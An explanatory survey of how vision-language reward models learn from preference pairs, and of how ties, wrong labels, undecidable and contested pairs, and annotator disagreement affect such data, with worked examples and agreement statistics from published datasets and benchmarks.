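# Ties, wrong labels and annotator disagreement in preference data for vision-language reward models

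## How a vision-language reward model learns from preference pairs

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. A reward model is a second model, trained to score answers as people (or a stand-in for them) would judge them. Developers use its scores to improve or filter what the first model writes. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training treats one answer as better in every pair, although many pairs have no clear winner.

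*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical pair. The prompt asks for a description of a photograph of two men in a small boat. In the chosen answer, one man stands near the centre of the boat, the other sits and rows, and there is a television on board. The rejected answer keeps most of this, including the television, but describes the standing man as sitting and gives the men fishing poles that are not in the photograph. Both answers read well, and someone who could not see the photograph might even pick the rejected one, since people expect fishing poles in a small boat.

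### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is to rank answers. In best-of-N sampling, a vision-language model samples N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. This does not change the answering model.

Reinforcement learning does change it. Here the score is the training signal, and the answering model π learns to maximise the average of

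r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt with its image, y is an answer sampled from π, r(x, y) is the reward, and π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, and β sets its weight. Without it, training tends to end in overoptimisation, where answers collect high rewards without being any better.

A reward model can also label new preference pairs more cheaply than people can. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists this use alongside the other two, and notes that reinforcement learning needs a reward model most where no rule can check the answer. For example, a program can check a sum against the known result, but no such program exists for checking whether a description of a boat is good.

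### Scalar reward heads and generative judges

Most scalar reward models start from a finished vision-language model. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) took InternVL2-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head, a linear layer that converts the last hidden states into a single number. The number of layers in the head can affect accuracy. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raised accuracy on one standard test set from 71.2% to 76.5% by replacing a single linear layer with two layers and a nonlinear function, but lost nearly all of that gain with three layers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) froze the whole vision-language model and trained only a linear head on one of its intermediate layers, which had 2,048 trainable parameters at the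 smallest model size.

A generative judge keeps its language layer. It receives the prompt and both answers together and writes which answer is better, often after some reasoning. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic training loss as −log π(l | s), where s is the text and image input, l is the label ("A" or "B") and π(l | s) is the probability that the judge assigns to that label. Newer judges learn by reinforcement learning instead, and get one point when the verdict matches the label and another when the output has the required format. Training therefore treats the preference label as the correct answer in this design too.

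A hybrid of the two writes a critique of each answer and then uses it to score the answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one in *MM-RLHF* and found that its accuracy depended largely on the critique. When critiques written by human annotators replaced the model's own, accuracy on their test set rose to about 90%.

A scalar model is fast but gives no reasons, and it never compares two answers directly because it scores each one in a separate pass. A judge model compares the answers and gives reasons for its verdict, but it has to generate text every time. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a scalar model that processes all N candidates in a single pass, so it can compare them directly without generating text.

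The evidence is mixed on whether generative or scalar reward models judge better. *R1-Reward* (2025), which introduced a generative judge trained by reinforcement learning, reports that a traditional scalar model performed poorly with 200,000 training samples. In the *BaseReward* comparison, also on about 200,000 pairs, R1-Reward scored 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench against 64.5% for the scalar model, but the scalar model led on VL-RewardBench by 75.6% to 71.4%. Much of the gap on Multimodal RewardBench came from safety and bias questions, where the scalar model scored 42.9%, below chance, and R1-Reward 99.6%, and from coding questions, where they scored 49.3% and 79.6%. Zhang and colleagues believe that R1-Reward answered these questions using knowledge already in its underlying model, and that a scalar model would catch up if its training data covered these areas. They kept the scalar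 design, largely because it takes less compute to run inside reinforcement learning.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Scalar reward models almost always learn through the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Write y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one. The model sets the probability that y_c is the preferred answer to

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

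and the loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

As before, x is the prompt with its image and r(x, y) is the reward for answer y. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. Training adjusts the parameters of r to minimize the average of L over all pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r), called the margin m. If the reward model gives both descriptions of the boat the same score, then m = 0, the predicted probability is one half, and the loss is 0.69. If the accurate description scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the description with the fishing poles scores two points higher, m = −2 and the loss is 2.13.

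The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m shows how strongly a pair pushes the model to widen that margin. It equals −(1 − σ(m)), and its size is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. That size is 0.88 at m = −2, 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.12 at m = 2. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a slightly larger margin always lowers the loss on a pair with a fixed winner.

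Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt does not change the margins between them, so the loss stays the same. Li and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning from one prompt to another. The scores rank the answers to a single prompt, but we can't tell from them alone whether an answer is good or just the better of two bad ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the answering model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the loss above but replaces r(x, y) with β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where π is the model being trained and π_ref is the starting model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

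### Where the labels come from

The loss needs to know which answer is y_c, and developers obtain that information in four main ways.

Preference pairs can come from people's rankings of answers, as in the MM-RLHF dataset. Zhang and colleagues gathered about 30,000 prompts on images, video and safety, and had several strong models answer them. Over two months, more than 50 annotators supervised by eight experts scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked the answers to each prompt and wrote down their reasons. The rankings yielded over 120,000 pairs. Image questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each to annotate, on average.

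An AI annotator, a model that labels preferences in place of a person, is far cheaper. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) built *VLFeedback* by collecting answers to 82,400 instructions from a pool of 12 vision-language models, with at least four models answering each instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4V then rated each answer on much the same three aspects as in MM-RLHF, and the answer with the higher average rating in each pair became the chosen one. The dataset has 399,400 pairs and cost about 0.004 dollars per instruction, which they estimate is one forty-fifth of the price of human annotation.

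When a question has a known answer, preference pairs can be made without anyone comparing the two responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, made most of MMPR this way, a dataset of mathematics, science, chart and similar problems. They sampled several worked solutions to each problem. A solution whose final answer matched the known one could serve as chosen, and any other solution as rejected, including those without a clear final answer. This produced about 2.5 million samples. For about 750,000 more, on instructions without a known answer, they cut a response in half and had the model complete it without the image. The original response counts as chosen and the version completed without the image as rejected.

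The pair with the boat comes from the fourth method, which adds errors to a good answer. For POVID, Zhou and colleagues took 17,000 examples from an existing instruction dataset, kept the original answers as the chosen ones, and had GPT-4V insert plausible errors to make the rejected ones. In descriptions, the errors are objects that often appear with those in the picture, such as the fishing poles, false relations between objects, and wrong attributes such as colours. In reasoning tasks, GPT-4V changed the reasoning steps and, where necessary, the conclusion.

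VLFeedback, MMPR and POVID were first used as data for DPO, but preference pairs like theirs can also train a reward model. Li and colleagues trained scalar reward models on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, a smaller human-labelled set. A model can lower its training loss with any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, even one unrelated to the image, and their results show this happening. When they removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy on unseen pairs from the same dataset fell only from 87.1% to 85.4% for VLFeedback, from 100% to 99.5% for POVID, and from 87.0% to 85.5% for RLHF-V. Inserted errors evidently leave a trace in the wording (in POVID, often descriptive detail that the question did not call for), and the reward model can learn to detect that trace instead of comparing the answer with the picture. Such shortcuts transfer poorly to other datasets.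 With images included, average accuracy was 91.4% on pairs from the training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

### What accuracy on the test sets means

Vision-language reward models are usually tested on three sets of labelled pairs. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, and *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) introduced the largest. The smallest comes from the MM-RLHF data.

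| Test set | Pairs | Contents | Reported measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | 749 on hallucination (answers that describe what the image does not show), 318 on reasoning, 183 general | Overall accuracy; macro average, the mean of the accuracies by category |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211, of which 4,711 released | Correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety, visual question answering | Accuracy, overall and by area |
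| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | Ten prompts from each category of MM-RLHF | Accuracy (ACC); ACC+ |

For a scalar model, accuracy (ACC) is the share of pairs in which r(x, y_c) is greater than r(x, y_r), regardless of the margin. For a generative judge, it is the share of verdicts that match the label. Because judges tend to favour an answer for its position, Li and colleagues ask for each verdict five times, with the answers in random order, and take the majority. ACC+ is stricter because it counts a prompt as correct only if the model orders every pair of answers to that prompt correctly. In the *BaseReward* experiments, a scalar model with a one-layer head scored 87.1% on ACC and 71.1% on ACC+.

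Several models have scored well below the 50% expected from guessing on VL-RewardBench, because Li and colleagues chose general and hallucination pairs that four small vision-language models all got wrong. One of the four, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored only 28.3% overall. GPT-4o, among the best at the time, scored 65.4%, and by 2026 the reward model of Zhang and colleagues had reached 83.5%. Small differences in accuracy deserve caution, especially on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where an accuracy of 90% on 170 pairs has a standard error of about 2.3 points even if the pairs are treated as independent, which they are not because several share a prompt.

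It is less settled whether a better score makes a reward model more useful. Li and colleagues found that generative judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated strongly (above 0.9) with the results of using them for best-of-N sampling on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports no such link for scalar heads on a frozen model. One of its heads, retrained on a model's own checked errors, reduced invented objects in captions by 5.1 points on the usual measure but scored lower on every reward benchmark than the head it replaced. Accuracy measures agreement with the labels of a particular test set, and its relation to practical use seems to depend on the kind of reward model.

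### Generated images and video

Reward models for generated images and video instead score images or clips against a text prompt. The loss has the same form. For a text x, a chosen image I_c and a rejected image I_r, it is −log σ( r(I_c, x) − r(I_r, x) ). Wang and colleagues train a single generative judge for both kinds of task. Some of the evidence about preference labels comes from image-generation datasets, which are large and often human-labelled. However, comparing two pictures for a caption is a different task from checking two descriptions against a photograph.

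## Tied, wrongly labelled, undecidable and contested pairs

A preference label can be doubtful because the pair is tied, wrongly labelled, undecidable or contested. We can mostly tell these cases apart by asking whether some fact settles which answer is better, and whether the annotator had access to that fact. A fact settles a pair when the image and the criteria in the instructions make one answer better for anyone who knows both.

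A wrong label marks the worse answer as chosen even though the evidence shows which answer is better. Suppose a photograph shows three bicycles outside a shop, with one of them reflected in the window. One answer counts three bicycles, the other counts four, and the annotator chooses four. The label is wrong because the photograph, which the annotator could see, shows only three bicycles and a reflection.

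A pair is undecidable when the annotator cannot settle it with the image, knowledge and instructions at hand. Suppose the question asks for the name on a street sign. One answer gives Mill Road, the other gives Hill Road, and the photograph is too blurred to tell. The actual name would settle the pair, but the annotator can't read it. With a chest X-ray, the image may be sharp, but a layperson lacks the medical knowledge to judge the answers.

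In a tied pair, the two answers are equally good or equally bad by the stated criteria. For example, "A brown dog is asleep on a red sofa" and "On a red sofa, a brown dog is sleeping" differ only in wording, so neither is better.

A contested pair is one on which informed annotators disagree because they weigh the criteria differently. For example, a prompt may ask what is happening in a picture. One answer says that a man is repairing a bicycle, and the other correctly adds the colour of the frame, the tool in his hand and the posters on the wall. Some annotators prefer the first because it is concise, and others prefer the second because it is more complete. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) traced disagreements in two text-only datasets to their causes and found that the amount of detail played a part in 38% of them in one dataset and 44% in the other.

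The two questions do not separate ties from contested pairs, because no fact picks a winner in either. The difference is that annotators have a preference in contested pairs but not in ties. Annotators who all answer "tie" therefore agree with each other. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe ties as shared indifference and contrast them with legitimate differences between people.

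"Wrongly labelled" describes the label, while "tied", "undecidable" and "contested" describe the pair, so the categories can overlap. An annotator who guesses at the blurred sign will pick the wrong name about half the time, and these guesses add to the flip rate ε, the share of labels that favour the wrong response. Separating wrong labels from undecidable pairs is still useful, because an annotator who looks again can correct a miscount but can only guess again at the sign.

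How well do these kinds fit the disagreements that people have about images? Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, took 44,955 questions about images on which ten people had not all given the same answer, and had five crowd workers per question pick the causes from a list of nine. Most of the list maps onto the four kinds:

- Poor image quality, missing visual evidence, and questions that need expertise or too much effort lead to undecidable pairs.
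- Synonyms, such as "round" and "circular", lead to ties.
- Matters of opinion lead to contested pairs.
- Careless answers lead to wrong labels.

Two causes of disagreement are harder to classify. When two answers differ in detail ("plane" versus "Boeing"), annotators who do not care about the detail see a tie, while those who do care prefer one answer. A pair with an ambiguous question might be undecidable or contested, depending on whether a clearer question would end the disagreement.

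Counting only causes that at least two workers picked, ambiguity was a cause in 81.3% of the questions and carelessness in 1.1%. Poor image quality affected 23.8% of questions from blind people, who had taken the photographs with their phones, but only 2.6% of those from a standard research dataset. More than half of the questions had three causes, so a preference pair may well be doubtful for more than one reason. The percentages do not apply to preference pairs, because the people answering wrote their own short answers instead of comparing two.

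### Both good and both bad

The two captions of the sleeping dog are both good. If both also mentioned a cat that is not in the photograph, they would both be bad but still tied. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the margin between their rewards, which should be zero in either case. A reward model therefore cannot learn from the tie alone whether the cat is in the photograph.

This is a serious gap for a reward model meant to penalise invented content. The model should score both captions with the cat below any accurate description of the photograph, but the pair contains no accurate description for comparison. If the instructions also force a choice, the annotator will probably choose the more fluent caption, and a caption with an invented cat enters the training data as a chosen answer. A forced choice between two accurate captions does less harm because the chosen answer is at least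 true.

Rating each answer separately preserves the distinction between two good answers and two bad ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a text-only study, adds ratings of good, normal or bad to preference pairs and trains the reward model to score each answer within the matching region of a fixed scale, so two good answers both score high and two bad ones both score low. This gives developers a threshold for rejecting an answer.

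### What a single label leaves out

The stored record for all of these examples looks the same whether the annotator had a firm preference, made a slip or guessed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they held no opinion. It places annotation responses on a spectrum from such "non-attitudes" to genuine preferences.

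More labels from new people may not help distinguish an exact tie from an evenly contested pair. Suppose annotator i chooses answer A with probability p_i each time the pair comes up. On an exact tie with a forced choice, p_i is 0.5 for everyone, provided nobody has a habit that favours one answer. On an evenly contested pair, p_i is 1 for half of the annotators and 0 for the other half. The expected vote share, the fraction of annotators who choose A, is 0.5 in both cases.

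Asking the same people again does separate the two. Write p̄ for the average of p_i over all annotators. The chance that one annotator gives the same answer twice, averaged over annotators, is

W = average of [ p_i² + (1 − p_i)² ]

and the chance that two different annotators agree is

B = p̄² + (1 − p̄)²

Subtracting one from the other gives

W − B = 2 Var(p_i)

where Var(p_i) is the variance of p_i across annotators. For the tie, W and B are both 0.5. For the contested pair B is also 0.5, but W is 1. The gap between W and B thus measures how far people differ from one another in a stable way, as long as they answer independently and do not simply remember their first choice.

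### Four tests and where they fail

The table gives the result that each test should produce in a clean case.

| Kind | Same annotator, asked later | More annotators | Sharper image or reference answer | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | Answer changes, or "no difference" | Even split, or agreement on a tie | No change | None, or trivial ones |
| Wrong label | Annotator usually corrects it | Majority against the label | Confirms the other answer | The image contradicts them |
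| Undecidable | Answer changes, or "can't tell" | Split, or many abstentions | Annotators converge | "I can't read the sign" |
| Contested | Same answer | Split that persists | Split remains | Different criteria |

**Asking the same annotator again.** *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed considering annotators' agreement with themselves alongside their agreement with each other. People who are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other probably have different perspectives, while low agreement of both kinds suggests an ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work. In the study, 16 crowd workers labelled 200 items from four text tasks twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time and matched each other's 66.7% of the time. By the algebra above, which extends to more than two labels, about three quarters of the disagreement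 between people (25.8 of the 33.3 percentage points) was inconsistency that they also showed individually. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items, so consistency on ordinary items may be higher.

To test the scheme, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the agreement rates. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 by task, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the scheme or the sorting could be at fault. Either way, repeat agreement alone is weak grounds for deciding which kind a pair is.

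Many slight preferences may be close to ties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged the same pairs of chatbot answers after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

The test can fail when annotators share a habit. If they all tend to favour the longer of two equally good answers, their labels will be stable and the tie will look like a clear win. Inconsistent labels do not always cancel out either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two text datasets was skewed in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

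**Asking more annotators** works best against individual slips, which other people are unlikely to repeat. It fails when annotators share a misperception. If everyone mistakes a reflection in a shop window for a fourth bicycle, the wrong label gets a unanimous vote, and repeating the test won't reveal the error. Small panels can also agree by chance. If four annotators guess independently on an exact tie, they will all choose the same response one time in eight.

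If annotators agree once a sharper image lets them read a sign, or once they have a reference answer, the pair was undecidable before. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested the effect of similar added context on ratings of word similarity and of the toxicity of online comments. Annotators gave a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. A wide range showed that a person was unsure, and ranges in different places on the scale showed that people disagreed. Adding context, such as a sentence using the word, reduced individual uncertainty by 21.4% on word similarity and 25.7% on toxicity for the most ambiguous tenth of items. Across all items, however, it slightly increased disagreement between people, by 2.06% and 3.54%, so information that makes annotators surer can also expose a dispute that their uncertainty had hidden.

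A reference answer has a narrower use. Annotators can use it to check how many bicycles are in an image, but not to decide how much detail a description should have. It may also be wrong, and a short one might lead annotators to favour short answers.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful version of this test. It uses a text task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any explanation for it, and 188 of the 500 items contained an error. Removing the rejected labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Keeping only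 the labels that a majority of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some items still had more than one accepted label, so the errors that annotators recognised do not explain all of the disagreement.

People also stand by explanations that others reject. For the label "neither", the people who wrote the explanations still accepted 92 of the 153 that failed one of the two checks. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers had swapped their preferences. Someone who accepts a choice they never made may well explain it too, in which case a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a real preference.

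Annotators could mark the part of the image they relied on. In *VQA Therapy* (2023), people tended to rely on the same region when their answers differed because the question was difficult. They often relied on different regions when their answers differed because of ambiguity or level of detail, but also when their answers were synonymous, so different regions would not prove that a pair is contested.

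### Two hard cases

Whether a pair is tied, contested or has a clear winner depends on the prompt and the annotation instructions as well as on the two answers. For example, suppose a photograph shows a market stall with four crates under a green awning. One answer says there are five crates, and the other says the awning is blue. If annotators must count errors, the pair is tied and both answers are bad, because each contains one error. If they must judge how serious the errors are, informed annotators may disagree, and the pair is contested. If the user asked for the colour of the awning, the miscount hardly matters, and the answer with the right colour is better.

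Annotators may also have noticed only one of the errors. Zhang and colleagues make this point about text, where people can miss an error or judge its impact differently. Showing annotators both errors would help to distinguish these two causes of disagreement. If the disagreement disappears, someone had overlooked an error, and if it remains, they weigh the errors differently.

A radiologist could settle the X-ray pair at once, but a layperson could not. Whether a pair is undecidable therefore depends on the annotator, and a dataset that does not record who labelled each pair loses that information. Some pairs are undecidable even for experts. If two radiologists disagree about what a faint shadow shows, they disagree about the image and not about how to weigh criteria, so the pair is undecidable for both of them rather than contested.

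### Are contested pairs only undecidable pairs with poor instructions?

An instruction to prefer the shorter of two correct answers would end the dispute over the man and his bicycle. VL-RewardBench uses a rule of this type in its reasoning section, where Li and colleagues prefer the more complete and logical of two correct solutions. One could therefore argue that the annotators did lack a fact, because they didn't know what the developers wanted.

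Whether that is right depends partly on what annotation is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model, in which annotators apply the designers' own judgement to more cases. The team behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, took this view, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also used a shared chat room to answer annotators' questions about edge cases. Under this model, a dispute over length is a gap in the instructions, at least where the designers agree among themselves. But if the aim is to learn what users want, a ruling from the designers makes the labels uniform even where users' preferences differ.

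People given the same instructions and facts can still rank accuracy and completeness differently, and the limited evidence suggests that guidelines remove only part of such disagreement. Chen and Zhang had annotators discuss disputed items and write new guidelines for others to follow. These guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. Better guidelines might have reduced it further, but some of the drop may have come from selecting the most extreme items, which tend to look less extreme when measured again.

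The objection probably holds for many pairs that look contested, since vague questions and incomplete instructions are common. It doesn't hold for pairs where annotators understand the instructions, have all the facts and still disagree. A stricter rule can give those pairs a single label, but only by adopting one side's weighting of the criteria.

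## How common doubtful pairs are in multimodal preference data

The best way to measure how common doubtful pairs are would be to have people sort a random sample of a multimodal preference dataset into valid, tied, wrongly labelled, undecidable and contested pairs. A brief search found no such audit of VLFeedback, MM-RLHF, WildVision, VisionArena or RLAIF-V (a dataset in which open models rate how faithful answers are to an image). The available evidence consists of agreement rates, tie votes and counts of pairs that passed some filter, and most of these figures combine several kinds of doubtful pair.

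### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs to which two annotators give the same label. Some labels would match even if neither annotator looked at the answers, so many papers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

Suppose one annotator prefers answer A on 60% of pairs, prefers B on 20% and calls 20% ties, while a second prefers A on 50%, prefers B on 30% and calls 20% ties. By chance they would match on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 40% of pairs. If they actually match on 70%, then kappa (κ) is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If both annotators instead used only two labels, each half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 70% match rate would give a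 kappa of 0.4.

Both statistics only count matches, so neither can distinguish the four kinds of doubtful pair. If 40% of the pairs in a dataset are exact ties, annotators guess on those, and everyone labels the rest correctly, two annotators will agree on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of pairs. Agreement is also 80% if there are no ties but each annotator independently picks the worse answer on 11.3% of pairs, since 1 − 2ε(1 − ε) ≈ 0.8 when ε = 0.113. Replacing the ties in the first example with evenly contested pairs, or with undecidable pairs that annotators settle by guessing, gives 80% too. If answers A and B are chosen equally often, kappa is 0.6 in every case.

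### Two human filters

Li and colleagues checked existing multimodal labels by hand when they built VL-RewardBench. For its general and hallucination sections they drew on VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, and 3,785 pairs reached the human stage. Three of the authors examined them, at about 65 seconds per pair, and two more reviewed what remained. They removed a pair if

- the chosen answer was worse than the rejected one, or both were incorrect;
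- both answers were correct and differed only in style, for example in length;
- the image was of poor quality or too low in resolution;
- the question needed expertise beyond graduate level.

These rules cover wrong labels, ties and undecidable pairs. The rule on style probably also removed some contested pairs, since some people care how long an answer is. Only 932 pairs (25%) remained. The paper's description of the check gives one total for all exclusions, so we can't tell how many pairs each rule removed.

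The three-quarters figure applies to a pool that Li and colleagues had already narrowed to pairs where four small vision-language models all disagreed with the label. That step concentrated bad labels, because a model that judges correctly will contradict a wrong label. The figure therefore doesn't show how common doubtful pairs are in multimodal preference data overall.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of the original labels are wrong, the rest are right, and each of the four models independently picks the better answer 70% of the time. All four contradict a correct label with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, and a wrong label with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so wrong labels make up 77% of the pairs that reach the human checkers. An exact tie, on which the models can only guess, passes the filter 6% of the time, so ties also get through more often than correctly labelled pairs. The real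 effect was probably weaker, because small models share weaknesses and often fail together on correctly labelled pairs.

For the reasoning section, Li and colleagues started with 1,204 pairs of answers by commercial models and kept 318. Their stated rules discard a pair only when both answers are incorrect. If they discarded pairs for no other reason, about three quarters of the original pairs were ties between two incorrect answers.

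On a sample of 100 pairs, kappa between annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and averaged 0.70, which means 85% raw agreement if each answer won half the time. Li and colleagues report the figure among the statistics of the finished benchmark. If the sample came from that benchmark, annotators who had refined the guidelines together still disagreed on roughly one pair in seven after the doubtful pairs had been removed.

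The other filter comes from a contest on recognising emotion. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,000 videos, each with two written descriptions of the emotion shown. Three annotators, drawn from a group of five who had passed a qualification test, chose the better description or called a tie. Lian and colleagues kept only the 380 pairs with "consensus" and then removed one tie, leaving 379.

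Lian and colleagues dropped 62% of their pairs for lack of consensus, which probably means they kept a pair only when all three annotators agreed. Elsewhere they list the labels as majority votes, but a majority rule can hardly explain so many dropped pairs. With three annotators and three options, a majority fails only if all three votes differ, which would happen on 22% of pairs if the annotators voted at random. If consensus did mean that all three agreed, at least one annotator dissented on 62% of the pairs, even though the annotators had been screened.

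Some of these dissents must be slips and others real differences in how people read a face, but the counts don't show the proportions. Emotions in video may also be harder to judge than objects in a photograph. Annotators could call a tie on any pair, but all three did so on only one pair in 1,000. They either seldom used the option or used it on different pairs. If ties were common in the original set, the consensus rule removed nearly all of them.

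### Agreement with and without images

In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the same procedure to measure annotator agreement on text-only and multimodal tasks. They sampled 100 pairs from each of eight tasks and had ten annotators compare the answers. Agreement was 73.2% for text questions and 62.5% for questions that combined text and an image. For the other six tasks, which involved video, audio or generated media, agreement was between 58.7% and 63.2%.

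The paper calls this figure human preference agreement in one place and human and AI agreement in another, and AI models took part in the annotation, so it is unclear whether the figures compare people with each other or with AI-assisted labels. The 10.7-point gap between text and image tasks is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 6.6 points if we treat each pair as one observation. All seven multimodal tasks had lower agreement than the text task, which is stronger evidence of a gap. However, the prompts and the answering models also differed, so the images may not be the whole cause.

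Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement with written feedback, adding a critique and suggested improvements to each answer. Agreement rose to 70.5% on the image task but barely changed on the text task (74.1%). Much of the additional disagreement on images may therefore have come from details that annotators overlooked or could not judge. But a critique can also lead annotators to the same opinion, which would raise agreement even on contested pairs.

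### Tie votes in arenas that accept images

An arena is a website where a user asks two models the same question and votes for the better answer. Arenas usually allow ties, which makes them the best source of multimodal tie rates.

*WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,076 votes from an arena for questions about images. Users chose the left answer 2,932 times and the right answer 2,839 times. They voted "tie" 979 times (12.1%) and "both bad" 1,326 times (16.4%), so they named no winner in 28.5% of votes.

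This only approximates the share of tied pairs. The ballot had no "can't tell" option, so some users may have voted for a tie when they could not check the answers. Users could also reasonably call both answers bad when one is worse, for example when one mentions a single object that isn't in the image and the other mentions three.

How often both answers are bad depends on what people ask. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) released 30,000 conversations with votes from a larger arena. The share of "both bad" votes was 11.3% for requests to describe an image, 20.6% for questions that required reading text in it, 29.4% for coding and 31.1% for homework problems. A dataset made mostly of image descriptions should contain fewer pairs of bad answers than one made of exam questions, so a single tie rate for all multimodal data would not be very informative.

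People agree less about whether a pair is tied than about which answer wins. In VisionArena, three doctoral students labelled 100 conversations that users had also labelled. The students agreed with each other 77% of the time when ties were left out and 59% when ties counted. Their agreement with users was 72% without ties and 56% with them. Part of the drop occurs because extra options make it harder to match by chance. But kappa among the students still falls from 0.54 to 0.41 if we assume chance agreement of 50% without ties and 30% with them, which is roughly what WildVision's vote shares imply.

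WildVision shows the same pattern with an AI annotator. GPT-4V's verdicts had a kappa of 0.56 with users' votes when only left and right votes counted, and 0.34 when ties and "both bad" votes were included. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4V agreed poorly with people on ties and sometimes failed to detect that both answers were bad. Human experts did better on a sample of 100 votes, matching users 72.5% of the time with a kappa of 0.59. An AI annotator's tie count is therefore a weak guide to how often people would call a tie.

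### What is known about VLFeedback

A brief search found no figure for the share of ties in VLFeedback. *LLaVA-Critic* (2024), which trains a model to evaluate other models' answers, used a random sample of 5,000 VLFeedback pairs with identical scores on all three rated aspects as examples of ties. The sample size shows only that such pairs make up at least about 1% of all pairs in the dataset.

The size of the dataset suggests a higher figure. Four answers to each of VLFeedback's 82,400 instructions would make 494,400 pairs, but the dataset has 399,400. Pairs with equal average ratings have no winner, so they may account for much of the missing 19%, though failed annotations could also account for some.

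Wrong labels are harder to count because someone has to check each answer against its image. Zhang and colleagues, who built DT2IT-MRM, argue that VLFeedback's labels are low quality because the AI annotator had no reference answers and tended to favour answers in certain positions or writing styles. They blame RLAIF-V's problems on the limited ability of the open models that labelled it. They add that datasets built by checking final answers, as MMPR largely is, can mark a solution as chosen even when its reasoning is wrong. These are plausible causes of wrong labels, but Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how many labels are affected.

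### Text-only data and generated images

Tie counts for text-only data are more complete. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a training objective with ties as a third outcome, reports tie counts for two popular text-only sources. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers, 17.0% of 383,000 pairs had identical scores. In a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, 29.4% of the pairs were ties.

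These two shares measure different things. The share of equal scores depends on how fine the scale is, since an annotator that can award 8.4 or 8.5 will produce fewer ties than one limited to whole numbers. A user's tie vote depends on whether they noticed a difference and cared about it.

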